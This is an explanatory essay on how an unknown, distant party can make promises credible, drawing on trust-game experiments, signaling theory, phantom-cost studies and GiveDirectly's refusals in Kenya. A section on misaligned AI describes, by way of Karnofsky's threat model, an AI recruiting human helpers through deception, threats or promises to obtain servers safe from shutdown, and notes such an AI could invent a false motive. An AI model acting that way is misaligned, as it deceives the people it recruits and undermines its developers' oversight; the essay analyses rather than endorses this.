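# How an unknown, distant party can make its promises believable to people who cannot check them

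## Why is a stranger's promise hard to believe?

A promise is credible when the person who hears it has good reason to expect the speaker to keep it. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied what makes promises credible, and many of their answers rely on the two sides knowing something about each other, or at least living under the same courts. When an offer comes from an unknown, distant party, most of that is missing. Targets of online fraud already face such offers. Some people who study AI risk expect them to also come from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and looks for humans willing to help it.

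Suppose an unknown sender emails someone and promises to pay $1,000 after they complete a task that will cost them $200 in time and expenses. The sender is the promisor, the party that offers a later payment or protection. The person who gets the email is the recipient, who has to act before the promisor has fully honoured the offer. The promisor defaults if the recipient does the work and the money never comes.

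Suppose also that the finished task is worth $1,500 to the promisor. The deal then leaves the recipient $800 ahead and the promisor $500 ahead. But once the work is in, the promisor already has the $1,500 in value, and sending the $1,000 only makes it poorer. The commitment problem is that both sides would like the promisor to keep the promise, but the recipient can foresee that the promisor will gain by breaking it, and so doesn't believe it.

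Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960, describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, and may be entirely sincere. Sincerity does not help, because the prisoner can still talk once he is free, and the two may find no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, to give him material for blackmail.

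### The trust game

Economists study the simplest version of this situation as the trust game. The recipient moves first and either acts or walks away. If the recipient acts, the promisor chooses between paying and keeping the money. They play once, and nobody outside the game will reward or punish either of them. Economists predict the outcome by reasoning backwards from the last move. A promisor that cares only about money will keep all $1,500 rather than pay and be left with $500. A recipient who works this out in advance expects to lose $200 by acting and so walks away, and together they miss out on a possible gain of $1,300.

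Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) tried this with real money in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Their design ruled out repeat play, contracts and threats of punishment. According to a page of the same title in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, both players in each of 32 pairs started with $10. The first player could send any part of it to an anonymous second player, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player could then return as much or as little as they liked. Backward reasoning predicts that the first player will send nothing.

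Thirty of the 32 first players sent something, $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10. Of the 28 second players who received more than a token amount, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first players ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a later survey of such experiments that put the usual return to trust at around zero.

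So the pure theory's prediction about strangers is too pessimistic, but the result gives little reason to trust the email. The players were all undergraduates at one university. The experimenters supplied the cash, so nobody had to wonder whether the second player had it. They also chose the second player, whereas an unsolicited offer comes from whoever finds it worth sending, so the share of frauds among such offers matters a great deal.

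Berg and colleagues also ran a second treatment, in which new pairs first read a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done but learned nothing about their own partner. First players sent about the same as before, $5.36 on average, but now received $6.46 back, a gain of $1.10. The evidence for the higher paybacks is fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level). If the effect is real, knowing something about how a group behaves can help even when its members stay anonymous.

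### How likely does payment have to be?

A recipient does not need certainty. Write *u* for any advance, meaning the part of the reward that the promisor pays before the recipient acts. Write *B* for the sum still promised, *p* for the chance that it arrives, and *c* for what acting costs the recipient. Accepting makes sense when

*u* + *pB* ≥ *c*.

The email offers no advance, so *u* is zero and the recipient should accept if *p* × $1,000 ≥ $200, which means a chance of payment of at least 20%. If the sender paid $100 of the $1,000 up front, the remaining $900 would have to cover only $100 of the recipient's cost, so a chance of about 11% would be enough.

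The rule justifies accepting fewer offers than it first seems to, for two reasons. First, the cost *c* has to include everything the recipient puts at risk. If the task carries a 5% chance of a $4,000 loss, say because it exposes a bank account, the expected cost rises by $200 and the required chance of delivery doubles to 40%. Second, *p* can fall as *B* rises. An offer of $10,000 instead of $1,000 seems to need only a 2% chance of delivery, but the larger promise costs the sender nothing extra to make, and the sender would save ten times as much by defaulting.

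The rule covers when accepting a promise is sensible, but people's actual choices also depend on something else. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) describes experiments in which a participant could keep $5 or hand it to a stranger, who would then have $20 and could either return $10 or keep it all. Someone indifferent to risk should hand over the money if the chance of getting the $10 is at least 50%. When participants in the first study were offered a lottery with the same stakes, they wanted a 62% chance of winning, on average. They put the chance that the stranger would return the $10 at only 45%. By their own numbers, about 30% of them should have handed over the money, but 64% did. They had also been too pessimistic, since 79% of the strangers chose to return the $10.

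Dunning and colleagues think the extra trust comes from politeness, because withholding the money feels like an insult to the other person's character. In one test, they let a coin flip decide whether the partner would pay, so the partner's character no longer mattered. The share who trusted fell from 67% to 44%, even though the coin slightly improved the participant's odds. It is unclear how far this carries over to a $200 task, since the most common reason participants gave for trusting was that only $5 was at stake. Still, people may accept promises more often than the odds justify when the promisor comes across as a person.

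The chance *p* is the product of two probabilities, the chance that the promisor will be able to deliver and the chance that it would then choose to. A recipient who is 90% sure that the sender has the money, but sees only a 10% chance that a sender with the money would pay, should put *p* at 9%, well short of the 20% needed. Evidence that raises one probability often leaves the other unchanged. A genuine bank statement shows that the sender could pay $1,000, but not that it would, because a rich cheat can produce one as easily as a rich honest person.

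### Talk and signals

A sender can't make its promise more believable by assuring a doubtful recipient that it always pays, because a liar can say this as easily as an honest sender. Such a statement is called cheap talk. Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when two friends agree where to meet. But here an honest sender and a cheat both want the recipient to say yes, so both will write the same email.

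Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an act can convince someone whom words cannot. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are but can see their education. In Spence's example, one group is worth 1 to the employer and another 2. Education up to a level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group does not get the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so the threshold must be above 1. The more productive group does if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, although in the example education makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer could not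 tell them apart.

A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for an honest promisor but not for a cheat. For a promise, the signal must cost a cheat more than they would gain by cheating. This is hard to achieve in the email's case, because a cheat gains $1,500 if the recipient accepts, while an honest promisor gains $500. To separate the two, a signal must cost the cheat more than $1,500 and the honest promisor less than $500.

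In Spence's example, both groups stood to gain the same rise in pay, so a difference in the cost of the signal was enough to separate them. Here, a cheating promisor gains $1,000 more from acceptance than an honest one, because it does not intend to pay. A signal must therefore cost the cheat over $1,000 more than it costs the honest promisor. An expensive website does not separate them, because it costs both about the same and the cheat can better afford it. The required difference is smaller if an honest promisor expects further business from people it has paid, because that business adds to what it gains by being honest.

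### What strangers usually have instead

Most deals between strangers never involve this kind of calculation. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), a report on a trust experiment, points out that much of economic life consists of transactions in which the two sides act at different times and enforcement is expensive. People order goods from shops they have never visited, and the goods usually arrive, so something more than promises must make these deals work.

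Courts help make promises believable. Schelling noticed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, so this right amounts to the power to make a promise. Even so, a contractor with no assets to pay damages may find no one to bargain with. Repeated dealing also helps. Schelling argues that many agreements hold only because cheating now would destroy future agreements that are worth more. Reputation extends this effect to third parties, who can look at how the promisor treated others. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, found that how often a partner had actually reciprocated was by far the most influential factor in whether people learned to trust them. Personal contact helps too, if only because it is harder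 to cheat in front of someone. Dunning and colleagues report that complete privacy left people as willing to trust as before but made their partners less likely to honour that trust.

A distant newcomer starts with none of these. The recipient does not know whom to sue and may not know which country's courts to approach. There are no past dealings to look at, and a dishonest party could just as easily promise future ones. Of the four, the newcomer could most plausibly acquire a record, by paying people who can later recognise it as the same party. But someone has to accept its first offer, and because a cheat with a ruined name can return under a new one, an honest newcomer faces the same suspicion.

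### When the promisor is an AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes blog essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an early account of how such an AI might recruit people. Karnofsky worried that AI systems acting against humanity would need property and servers safe from shutdown, and that human allies could rent these for them. The essay lists manipulation, deception, threats and "genuine promises" as ways to win such allies. The promises would be roughly that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

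That list includes both deception and genuine promises, and a person who received such a message could not tell from the wording which it was. A promise of "better" treatment is also vaguer than a promise of $1,000. Schelling observed that when performance is a matter of degree, a bargain may need an arbitrary line between keeping it and breaking it. "Better" treatment has no such line, so even afterwards the two sides could disagree about whether the promise had been broken.

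One basic difference between an AI promisor and a human stranger is how many people each can reach. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. A human swindler has to divide limited time among targets, while a system on that scale could hold a separate conversation with every recipient at once.

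An AI system's promise is also hard to believe because the AI lacks what Schelling calls the right to be sued. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own money in its own name, sign a contract or appear in court as a defendant. Most AI systems have a company behind them that can do all of these things, but a misaligned AI making its own offers would be acting without that company's consent, and probably against its wishes.

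An AI system's promise is also hard to believe because its identity is not fixed: a developer can copy, retrain or delete it. Deletion would leave the system unable to pay when the money is due, even if it fully meant to. Retraining could leave it unwilling, by changing what it wants. Copying makes both ability and willingness harder to judge, because it is not obvious which copy owes the debt.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a similar distinction about bargains between AI systems and humanity as a whole in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Negotiations can fail because AI capabilities are so hard to measure that the two sides disagree about who would win a fight. They can also fail because neither side can trust the other to keep the terms while the balance of power is shifting.

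*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the point about willingness most forcefully. It imagines a young AI that offers humanity a share of the future in return for permission to grow far more capable. Even if the AI could bind itself, the essay argues, people could not tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake by the AI about what it will later want. The essay compares this to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, then by the acceptance rule the buyer should pay $8,000 only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. Suppose the salesmen can tell which customers know about engines, and sell good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. A mechanic's satisfaction is then very weak evidence for an ordinary buyer. Satisfied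 recipients would be equally weak evidence about an AI that could judge which of them were able to check on it.

The essay grants that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people and that way of talking still shapes much of what they do. Its argument therefore applies most to promises due after an AI has become much more powerful, and much less to a short-term promise, such as paying $1,000 next Friday.

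## How do people react when a stranger offers them money?

A bigger reward can make people think the stranger is less likely to pay. If the offer is far more than the situation calls for, people may also suspect that accepting will harm them, and some turn down an offer they would have accepted for less money or for none.

In *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024) reported ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They call a hidden drawback that people infer from an offer that seems too generous a "phantom cost". In their theory, people look for such drawbacks when they expect the other party to act in its own interest but it seems not to, with no explanation. The drawbacks are "phantom" only in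 that the offer doesn't mention them, and they may be real.

### Cookies, wages and cheap flights

In the first experiment, a student assistant, "Tom", walked up to people sitting alone on a university campus and told them he had cookies left over from a meal with friends. He offered some of them a cookie and offered others $2 to eat one. In the final sample of 182 people, 39.4% of those offered just a cookie ate it, compared with only 20.5% of those offered $2. Many people, especially those who refused, told Tom they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

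Presumably few of them doubted that Tom would hand over the $2, but they suspected something was wrong with the cookie. In the acceptance rule, the money raised the expected cost *c* and left the chance of payment *p* roughly unchanged. The same thing can happen with the email from the previous section. Suppose it offers $10,000, and the size of the offer makes the recipient suspect a 10% chance of legal trouble that would cost them $50,000. Including the $200 for the task itself, the expected cost is then $5,200, so the recipient needs a 52% chance of payment to accept, instead of 2%. If the original $1,000 offer arouses no such suspicion, they need only a 20% chance.

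In the next three experiments, people read a scenario online and rated what they would do. A stranger offered them an ice cream sandwich, asked them to open the door of their apartment building, or offered them a ride home from the airport. In half the versions, the stranger also offered them $100. The money made people less willing to agree in all three experiments. When explaining their choice about the ice cream, 71% of those offered $100 mentioned a risk, compared with 46% of the others. People wrote about poison and drugs in the ice cream, robbery in the apartment building, and kidnapping on the ride home. Vonasch and colleagues note that people could have imagined more ordinary problems, such as a poor product, but mostly feared what the stranger might do to them.

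The wage experiments varied the size of the offer. Participants imagined being a construction worker who usually earns $15 an hour and sees a job advertised at anything from $5 to $960. Willingness to take the job rose with pay up to about $35 an hour and then fell. On a scale from −10 to +10, willingness averaged 4.09 at the normal wage and 0.58 at $960. Truck drivers' wages gave a similar curve, peaking around $40, twice the normal rate, although the rise to that peak narrowly missed statistical significance. In Iran, 505 people considered a cleaning job that normally paid 5,000 toman an hour. On a seven-point scale, their willingness averaged 5.01 at the normal wage, 5.67 at double and 4.50 at twenty times.

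In *Too good to be true*, an article for general readers, Vonasch (2024) describes how people's suspicions grew with the pay. At a few dollars above the usual wage, they expected harder work or more responsibility and thought the money was worth it. At more than $900 an hour, they imagined driving for the mob, carrying radioactive waste or smuggling drugs. Vonasch also writes that most people rejected the job at that wage. However, although extravagant pay made the jobs less attractive than normal pay did, the average response was still slightly on the willing side of neutral in both the American study (0.58) and the Iranian one (4.50).

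People also differ in how easily they become suspicious. In another version of the construction job, the advertised pay was either $15 or $22. Participants who scored high on a test of general distrust imagined clearly more hidden costs at $22 than at $15, while those who scored low did not. Distrustful participants valued the extra money about as much as the others did, but they were more likely to suspect a catch.

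The last two experiments tested whether giving a reason helps. In one, a woman in a park recommends a path. Depending on the version, she offers no money, offers $20 to anyone who walks down it, or offers the $20 and explains that she is on a game show and will win if more people go that way. In the other, people choose among three flights between Indonesian islands. Two cost $235 and $275. Depending on the version, the third costs $205, $15 with no explanation, or $15 because, according to a guidebook, the seats are small and uncomfortable. The table gives average willingness to take the path or the cheapest flight.

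| Scenario and scale | Ordinary offer | Generous, no reason | Generous, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park path (−3 to +3) | 1.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| Cheapest flight (−10 to +10) | 5.26 | −1.07 | 1.44 |

Giving a reason restored about 60% of the lost willingness for the path and about 40% for the flight. Bad seats helped to sell the ticket because people who didn't know about them were imagining crashes. The information about the seats came from a guidebook with no obvious interest in selling the ticket. The game show was only the woman's own story, but people were still much more willing to walk down the path after hearing it.

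These findings may not fully carry over to real decisions. Young (2024), in *Overly good deals put us off*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, notes that most of the research asked people what they would do in hypothetical situations, some of them extreme. Only the cookie experiment recorded what people actually did.

In a direct counterexample, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine a human or a robot offering them a used car worth $30,000 for either $29,900 or $5,000. At $5,000, people were more suspicious of the car, the seller and the seller's manager, but they were also more likely to buy. The lower price multiplied the odds of a purchase by 2.8 when the seller was human and by 7.5 when it was a robot.

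So unexplained generosity reliably makes people suspicious, but they refuse only if the harm they imagine outweighs the gain. Perhaps it didn't with the car because a buyer can picture the worst case, which is losing $5,000 on a bad car, whereas a job at $960 an hour could end in prison. If so, a vague task from an unknown sender is more like the job than the car, since the recipient can't easily tell how badly it might go.

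### When the stranger is a machine

Vonasch and colleagues predicted that a generous robot or AI might arouse less suspicion if people do not see it as a conscious agent with interests of its own. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tested this in *Too good to be true* by repeating the cookie experiment on a campus with either a man or Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. Among the 224 people in the final in-person sample, adding $2 to the offer cut acceptance from 65% to 24% with the man and from 61% to 30% with the robot. People evidently thought that the robot might also have a reason for paying them.

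In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied what people think a robot intends when it offers them money. They gave 664 Americans a written scenario with a picture. Each participant imagined looking for parking in an unfamiliar area when a robot or a man pointed out a free space and, in half the versions, offered $10 to anyone who parked there. The five robots ranged from Jibo, which has almost no human features, to Geminoid, a close copy of the man in the human version.

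On a seven-point scale, suspicion averaged 3.1 without the $10 and 4.6 with it. People were most suspicious of the man, then of the robot Geminoid, and less suspicious of the other four robots. But the $10 raised suspicion by a similar amount whoever offered it.

Participants also wrote down why they thought the agent had made the offer. The researchers sorted these answers into mechanical explanations, such as programming or a malfunction, and mental ones, such as what the agent wanted, believed or intended. People gave fewer mental explanations for the robots than for the man. When a robot added the unexplained $10, however, mental explanations became more common and mechanical ones less common. Paying people to use a parking space makes a robot seem to want something, rather than just do its job of pointing out the space. Some participants also imagined a person controlling the robot from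 a distance, and those who were more suspicious of the robot were also more suspicious of that person.

This study measured first impressions of a story, since no participant parked a car or stood to receive $10. Robots that seemed warm and rational aroused less suspicion, but participants rated the robots' character only after reading the offer, so a suspicious offer may have made the robots seem less warm. Lebrun and colleagues still warn that someone could deliberately design a robot to lower suspicion and hide malicious intent.

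The car study suggests that people are more lenient with machines because they see them as less self-interested. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human seller's self-interest at 5.3 and the robot's at 2.8. Describing the seller as more autonomous raised both ratings. Such leniency would be a mistake with a misaligned AI. None of these experiments involved software that writes to people, so it is unclear how much of the leniency would extend to an email.

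### GiveDirectly in Homa Bay

The best real test so far was an unintended one by GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor households, mostly through their mobile phones, and lets them spend it as they like. Business Insider's *A revolutionary experiment in giving 6,000 people free money* put the usual refusal rate in GiveDirectly's East African programmes at 4% to 6%.

In July 2015, GiveDirectly began working in Homa Bay, a county in western Kenya, where it offered each eligible household about $1,000, roughly a year's income, in three instalments. According to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016), about 45% of the households it spoke to in and around the county declined. In one subcounty, Rachuonyo East, the refusal rate stayed at around 40% for weeks. In *The gift of free money* (2022), Mario Schmidt, an anthropologist who had been visiting the area for about ten years,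 puts refusals in the county at almost half.

GiveDirectly had the money and meant to pay. It asked for no work in return, so by the acceptance rule even a small chance of payment should have been enough for households to accept. Those that refused must have seen some other downside.

Schmidt collected rumours about the transfers. People called them "blood money" and said that a cult would later demand the sacrifice of a child or another relative. They spoke of banknotes that turned into venomous snakes, phones with a direct line to the devil, and a Norwegian cult that abducted children for childless couples in Scandinavia. Some recipients thought GiveDirectly's motto was "You live well, but you live short". In an article for The Elephant, Schmidt wrote that most of those who refused saw the offer as an exchange with unseen actors, in which the terms would come only after the money.

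Some of the rumours had ordinary origins. People said that GiveDirectly's phones would charge under a person's armpit. A man told Schmidt that this story came from female field officers, who walked between homesteads without bags and carried their tablets under their arms. In western Kenya, a visitor with a bag invites questions about what is in it, so going without one was also a way to avoid suspicion. *Free money's ideological nature*, by Lassak and Schmidt, also describes a market trader who did not know where the money came from and distrusted GiveDirectly because it had no office in her town, employed no locals and seemed to work in secret.

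Other people spread rumours because they had something to lose. A former GiveDirectly officer told Schmidt that one elected politician had tried to become the charity's local representative and get hold of the money, and turned against the programme when this failed. GiveDirectly's *comments on participation figures* also list pressure and threats from local elites among the reasons people stay out of aid programmes.

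GiveDirectly considered leaving the area but stayed, partly because it had a large research project there. It set up a local outreach team, went on the radio, recruited local opinion leaders and used testimonials from past recipients, though a fraudster could supply those too. Refusals fell from 80% to 20% within two months in parts of one subcounty, Nyando, but barely changed in Rachuonyo East over a similar period. GiveDirectly tried several things at once and reported no comparison group, so nobody can say which of them worked.

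### Was it disbelief?

GiveDirectly's own explanation was that people found it hard to believe a new organisation would hand out a year's income without conditions, so they made up stories to account for the offer. This is very close to the theory of phantom costs, and it suggests that explaining the programme better would help.

Schmidt objects to treating refusal as a technical problem with a technical fix. In this account, people around Homa Bay had enough information about the transfer but did not think money could be given free of obligation, because a gift ties the recipient to the giver. A recipient therefore needs to know who the giver is and what the giver will expect. GiveDirectly told people that the donors were anonymous, lived far away and expected nothing. This left both questions open, and people came up with their own answers. Some thought the money was a bargain with the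 devil, while others thought the donors were testing them and would give more if they spent it on things an inspector could see, such as a new roof.

One man who had refused the $1,000 gave Schmidt an interview, then turned down 500 shillings (about $5) offered as thanks for his time. His father and his church had taught him not to take anything for free. He laughed and said that as the host, he should have been giving something to his visitors. More information about GiveDirectly's finances would hardly have changed his mind. Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’* quotes a psychologist who says something similar about the cookie experiments, that people may avoid excessive generosity because it could put them in someone's debt.

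Schmidt's interviews are good evidence of how people reasoned, but even after later visits there were only about forty, too few to show how common each reason was. The fall in Nyando is consistent with both explanations, because radio broadcasts and opinion leaders supply information, as GiveDirectly's explanation requires, but also associate the money with familiar people, which should help if Schmidt is right. Homa Bay may also have been unusual. GiveDirectly says that programmes for HIV, clean water and education had met resistance there too, so the size of the gift can't be the only reason people refused it.

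By contrast, more than 95% of households accepted the money in Siaya, the Kenyan county where GiveDirectly had worked before. A rumour there held that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, had arranged with the politician Raila Odinga to send American money straight to western Kenya, bypassing a central government that many people there believed had stolen two elections. Field officers told Schmidt that such stories helped the programme gain acceptance. Like the rumours about snakes, this one had nothing to do with how GiveDirectly worked, but it attributed the money to a known sender with an understandable motive. The rumour was probably not essential to acceptance, since more than 96% of households also accepted in both Uganda and Rwanda.

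A village in Malawi refused for another reason. GiveDirectly's *A Bizarre Baraza* (2019) describes how three field officers came to a village of about 70 households to hold a baraza, or introductory meeting, while the chief was away. The list of households was incomplete because rains had destroyed many houses and some families had moved in with relatives. Word spread that some families would get nothing. The officers promised to correct the list, but the crowd did not believe them, and the officers left in fear. Only five women and the chief came to a second meeting. GiveDirectly then paid other villages in the area. After seeing how the money helped one nearby, the chief went to GiveDirectly's office to apologise and ask it to return. The whole village attended the third meeting.

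These villagers objected because the gift might leave out some of their neighbours, not because they thought the money was cursed. They didn't trust a stranger's assurance that everyone would be included, but the payments nearby convinced them. GiveDirectly concluded that it should hold these meetings only with the chief present and explain early on that every household gets paid.

### A modest offer with a believable motive

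A stranger could try to reduce suspicion by offering less. In the wage experiments, people liked pay of up to about double the normal rate, but more than that tended to put them off. However, a smaller reward compensates less for the risk of not being paid. If the email offered $400 for the $200 task instead of $1,000, the recipient would need a 50% chance of payment to break even, rather than 20%. The smaller offer is therefore more effective only if it reduces suspicion enough to make up for that difference.

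Explaining the larger offer may work better. The sender could say that the finished task is worth $1,500 to it, which makes paying $1,000 look like ordinary business. This would reassure a recipient who suspects a catch, but not one who doubts that the money will come, because it explains why the sender wants the task done and not why it would pay afterwards.

Stating a motive also proves little, because anyone can make one up. A liar can choose whichever reason the recipient will find most natural, while an honest promisor has to give its real reason, however strange it sounds. GiveDirectly's true account of itself persuaded only about half of Homa Bay, while a false story about Obama helped it in Siaya. A misaligned AI that wanted help against its developer would have an even less reassuring motive, so it would be more tempted to invent a different one.

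## What does payment in advance prove?

A sender that cannot resolve a recipient's doubts by explanation can pay part of the reward in advance. The advance reduces the recipient's risk even if the sender is a cheat, because it covers part of the cost of acting. But it is usually only weak evidence that the sender is honest.

In the $1,000 offer for a $200 task, an advance of $100 lowers the chance of payment that the recipient needs to break even from 20% to about 11%. If the task costs *c* and the sender pays *u* of the total reward *R* in advance, that chance is (*c* − *u*)/(*R* − *u*), which reaches zero when the advance covers the whole cost. A recipient who has been paid $200 in advance can do the task without believing anything else the sender writes, provided that $200 is all they have at risk.

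The recipient must be able to keep the money, though. If the sender can still cancel the cheque, the recipient just has another promise.

### What a cheat would pay

Whether the $100 is a costly signal depends on how much the recipient's act is worth to the promisor. Call this value *g*, which is $1,500 in this example. A cheat that pays an advance *u*, gets the finished task and then defaults gains *g* − *u*, so it will pay any advance smaller than *g*. An honest promisor gains $500 however it divides the $1,000. The table shows what each gains if the recipient does the task.

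| Advance | Chance of the rest that the recipient needs | Honest promisor's profit | Cheat's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $500 | $1,500 |
| $100 | 11% | $500 | $1,400 |
| $200 | 0% | $500 | $1,300 |
| $1,000 | nothing left to pay | $500 | $500 |

Only an advance of more than $1,500 would deter the cheat, and no honest promisor would pay that much for a task worth $1,500. The $100 advance therefore does not distinguish an honest promisor from a cheat. It shows that the sender had $100 and values the task at $100 or more.

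Payment in advance can still be useful evidence if many offers come from senders with little to gain. Suppose that of 100 such emails, 10 come from honest senders and 90 from cheats, and that 60 of the cheats only want a working phone number to sell for a few dollars. None of those 60 will send $100. Of the 40 senders that might, 10 are honest, so the base rate (the share of honest offers) rises from 10% to 25%. The offer was not worth accepting before, but now it seems to be. However, the remaining 30 cheats expect to get the most out of a recipient, who may then be risking much more than $200.

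An advance also reduces what the promisor would save by defaulting. This matters only if defaulting costs the promisor something. For example, a promisor that would lose $950 of future business by defaulting would default if it owed $1,000, but would pay if a $100 advance had reduced the debt to $900.

For a misaligned AI, *g* could be very large. To survive, it might need someone to rent it a server that its developer could not shut down. Any advance it could plausibly offer would then be smaller than *g*, so the advance would be no evidence that it meant to pay the rest. If it had stolen the money, the advance would cost it less than its face value.

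### Two dollars now or ten dollars later

Survey researchers often mail people a little money with a questionnaire, and have compared this with promising money afterwards. Rao (2020), in *Cost effectiveness of pre- and post-paid incentives for mail survey response*, reports an experiment with 1,000 addresses near the University of Chicago. Some households received a $2 bill with the survey, and others were promised a $10 or $20 gift card for returning it. The response rate was 48.5% with the $2 bill, 33.5% with the promise of $10 and 42.4% with the promise of $20. The $2 bill's lead over the $10 promise was almost certainly not due to chance, but its lead over the $20 promise could have been.

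*Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks* (Wiant, Geisen and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger trial that kept the amount the same. The researchers sent a survey to American cancer doctors and randomly chose who got a $50 cheque at the start and who was promised one. Among the doctors who got the cheque first, 41% completed the survey, compared with 29% of the others.

Few recipients can have doubted that the senders would pay as promised. The senders were a well-known university and the US National Cancer Institute, whose survey came with a letter of support from the doctors' professional society. So distrust probably doesn't explain the results. And a household that cared only about money would have kept the $2 and thrown the survey away, since the $2 did not depend on an answer.

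*How Cash Incentives Affect Survey Response Rates and Cost*, an article by Marlar and Schreiner for the polling company Gallup, offers other explanations. Cash visible through the envelope gets people to open it, and a gift makes them feel they owe something in return. In Gallup's 2010 test with 29,980 households, adding a $1 bill raised the response rate from 11.8% to 26.3%. Marlar and Schreiner also think a small advance makes people more confident that a promised payment will arrive. That may be true, but none of these trials measured it.

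Paying in advance therefore gets strangers to act, at least by post, though Gallup treats payment before and after as equally effective for web surveys. But a cheat can create a feeling of obligation with the same $2 bill, so the higher response rates don't show that recipients have learned anything about the sender.

### When recipients keep the money and do nothing

An advance also creates a risk for the promisor, because the recipient can take the money and not act. A purely selfish recipient has less reason to act after getting the $100, because they keep it either way. They would do the $200 task only for the remaining $900, which requires a 22% chance of payment. The 11% figure applies to people who treat accepting the advance and doing the task as one decision, perhaps because they would feel bad about keeping the money without doing the task.

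Many people keep money sent in advance without doing what the sender asked. In October 2022, Gallup mailed 15,000 households a survey invitation with $1, $2 or $5 in cash. According to Marlar and Schreiner, 16.8% of those sent $1 responded, compared with 17.4% for $2 and 21.4% for $5. The households that didn't respond broke no promise, since Gallup offers the money as thanks for considering the request, and some may never have opened the envelope. For each completed survey, Gallup sent out about $6 in cash when it used $1 bills and about $23 when it used $5 bills.

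This risk hurts honest promisors more than cheats. Suppose the sender of the $1,000 offer pays $100 in advance to everyone it contacts, and one in five does the task. For each completed task, an honest sender receives $1,500 in value and pays the remaining $900, leaving $600. That averages $120 per person contacted, or $20 after the advance. A cheat keeps the whole $1,500, which averages $300, or $200 after the advance. To break even, the honest sender needs one recipient in six to do the task, while the cheat needs one in fifteen. If only one in ten did it, honest senders would lose money by offering the advance, but cheats would still profit.

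The payer also needs all the money at the start. Advancing $100 to each of a million people costs $100 million before anyone has done anything. *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys* mentions an earlier trial in which 34% of doctors responded when given cash up front, but only 10% when promised a cheque. The paper's researchers still judged prepayment too expensive for their own very large mailing list.

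A sender can limit the loss by sending money that can be recovered if nobody uses it. Chen, Sprague and colleagues (2016), in *Take the money and run?*, emailed a $50 gift card code to 177 clinicians at a Boston hospital and told them it would expire after four months. Of the 62 who did not complete the survey, only one spent the card. The researchers got refunds for the unused codes and paid $3,700 instead of $8,850. Only 6% of the doctors who ignored the survey by Wiant and colleagues cashed their $50 cheques.

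A stranger probably couldn't count on such restraint. Chen and colleagues point out that their request came from a colleague at the same hospital, which may have made people feel accountable, and that some clinicians may not have read far enough to notice the gift. A code that the sender can cancel is also less reassuring when the recipient doesn't know who the sender is.

### Half a banknote or one shoe

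Some part payments are useless without the rest. Suppose the sender tears ten $100 notes in half, posts one set of halves to the recipient and promises to send the other set after the task, and that no bank will exchange half a note. The recipient gains nothing by taking the halves and doing no work. The sender gains nothing by keeping its own halves, because it gave up the $1,000 when it tore the notes. This avoids the commitment problem, which arises when the sender would profit from breaking its promise.

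Achille Lauro, a shipowner who became mayor of Naples in the 1950s, supposedly bought votes this way. TIME's *King of the South*, published while he was in office, reported that he gave voters thousands of left shoes and promised the other shoe "when you vote right". But according to *Naples rallies to the right*, an article in The Independent (Clough, 1994), people got one shoe for promising to vote for Lauro and the other when he won.

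TIME's report dates from close to the events but covers the story in half a sentence and cites no source, and Clough wrote decades later. Lauro probably did hand out single shoes, but it is unclear what voters had to do to get the second one. Rewarding people for voting "right" requires knowing how each of them voted, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent. If the second shoe depended instead on who won the election, which everyone can see, a voter who stayed at home would also get it.

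In a theoretical paper, Hanusch and Keefer observe that vote buying seems to thrive where politicians lack credibility. Payment before the election suits voters who don't believe politicians' promises about what they will get afterwards, but those voters can take the cash and vote for somebody else. They gain less by doing this if the advance payment is only the left shoe of a pair.

Matched halves still leave the recipient with two problems. The sender has no reason to keep the other halves, but it may not send them if posting them costs a few dollars or might reveal its address. It could also demand more, because the halves are useless to the sender but worth $1,000 to the recipient, who might well pay another $300 to get them.

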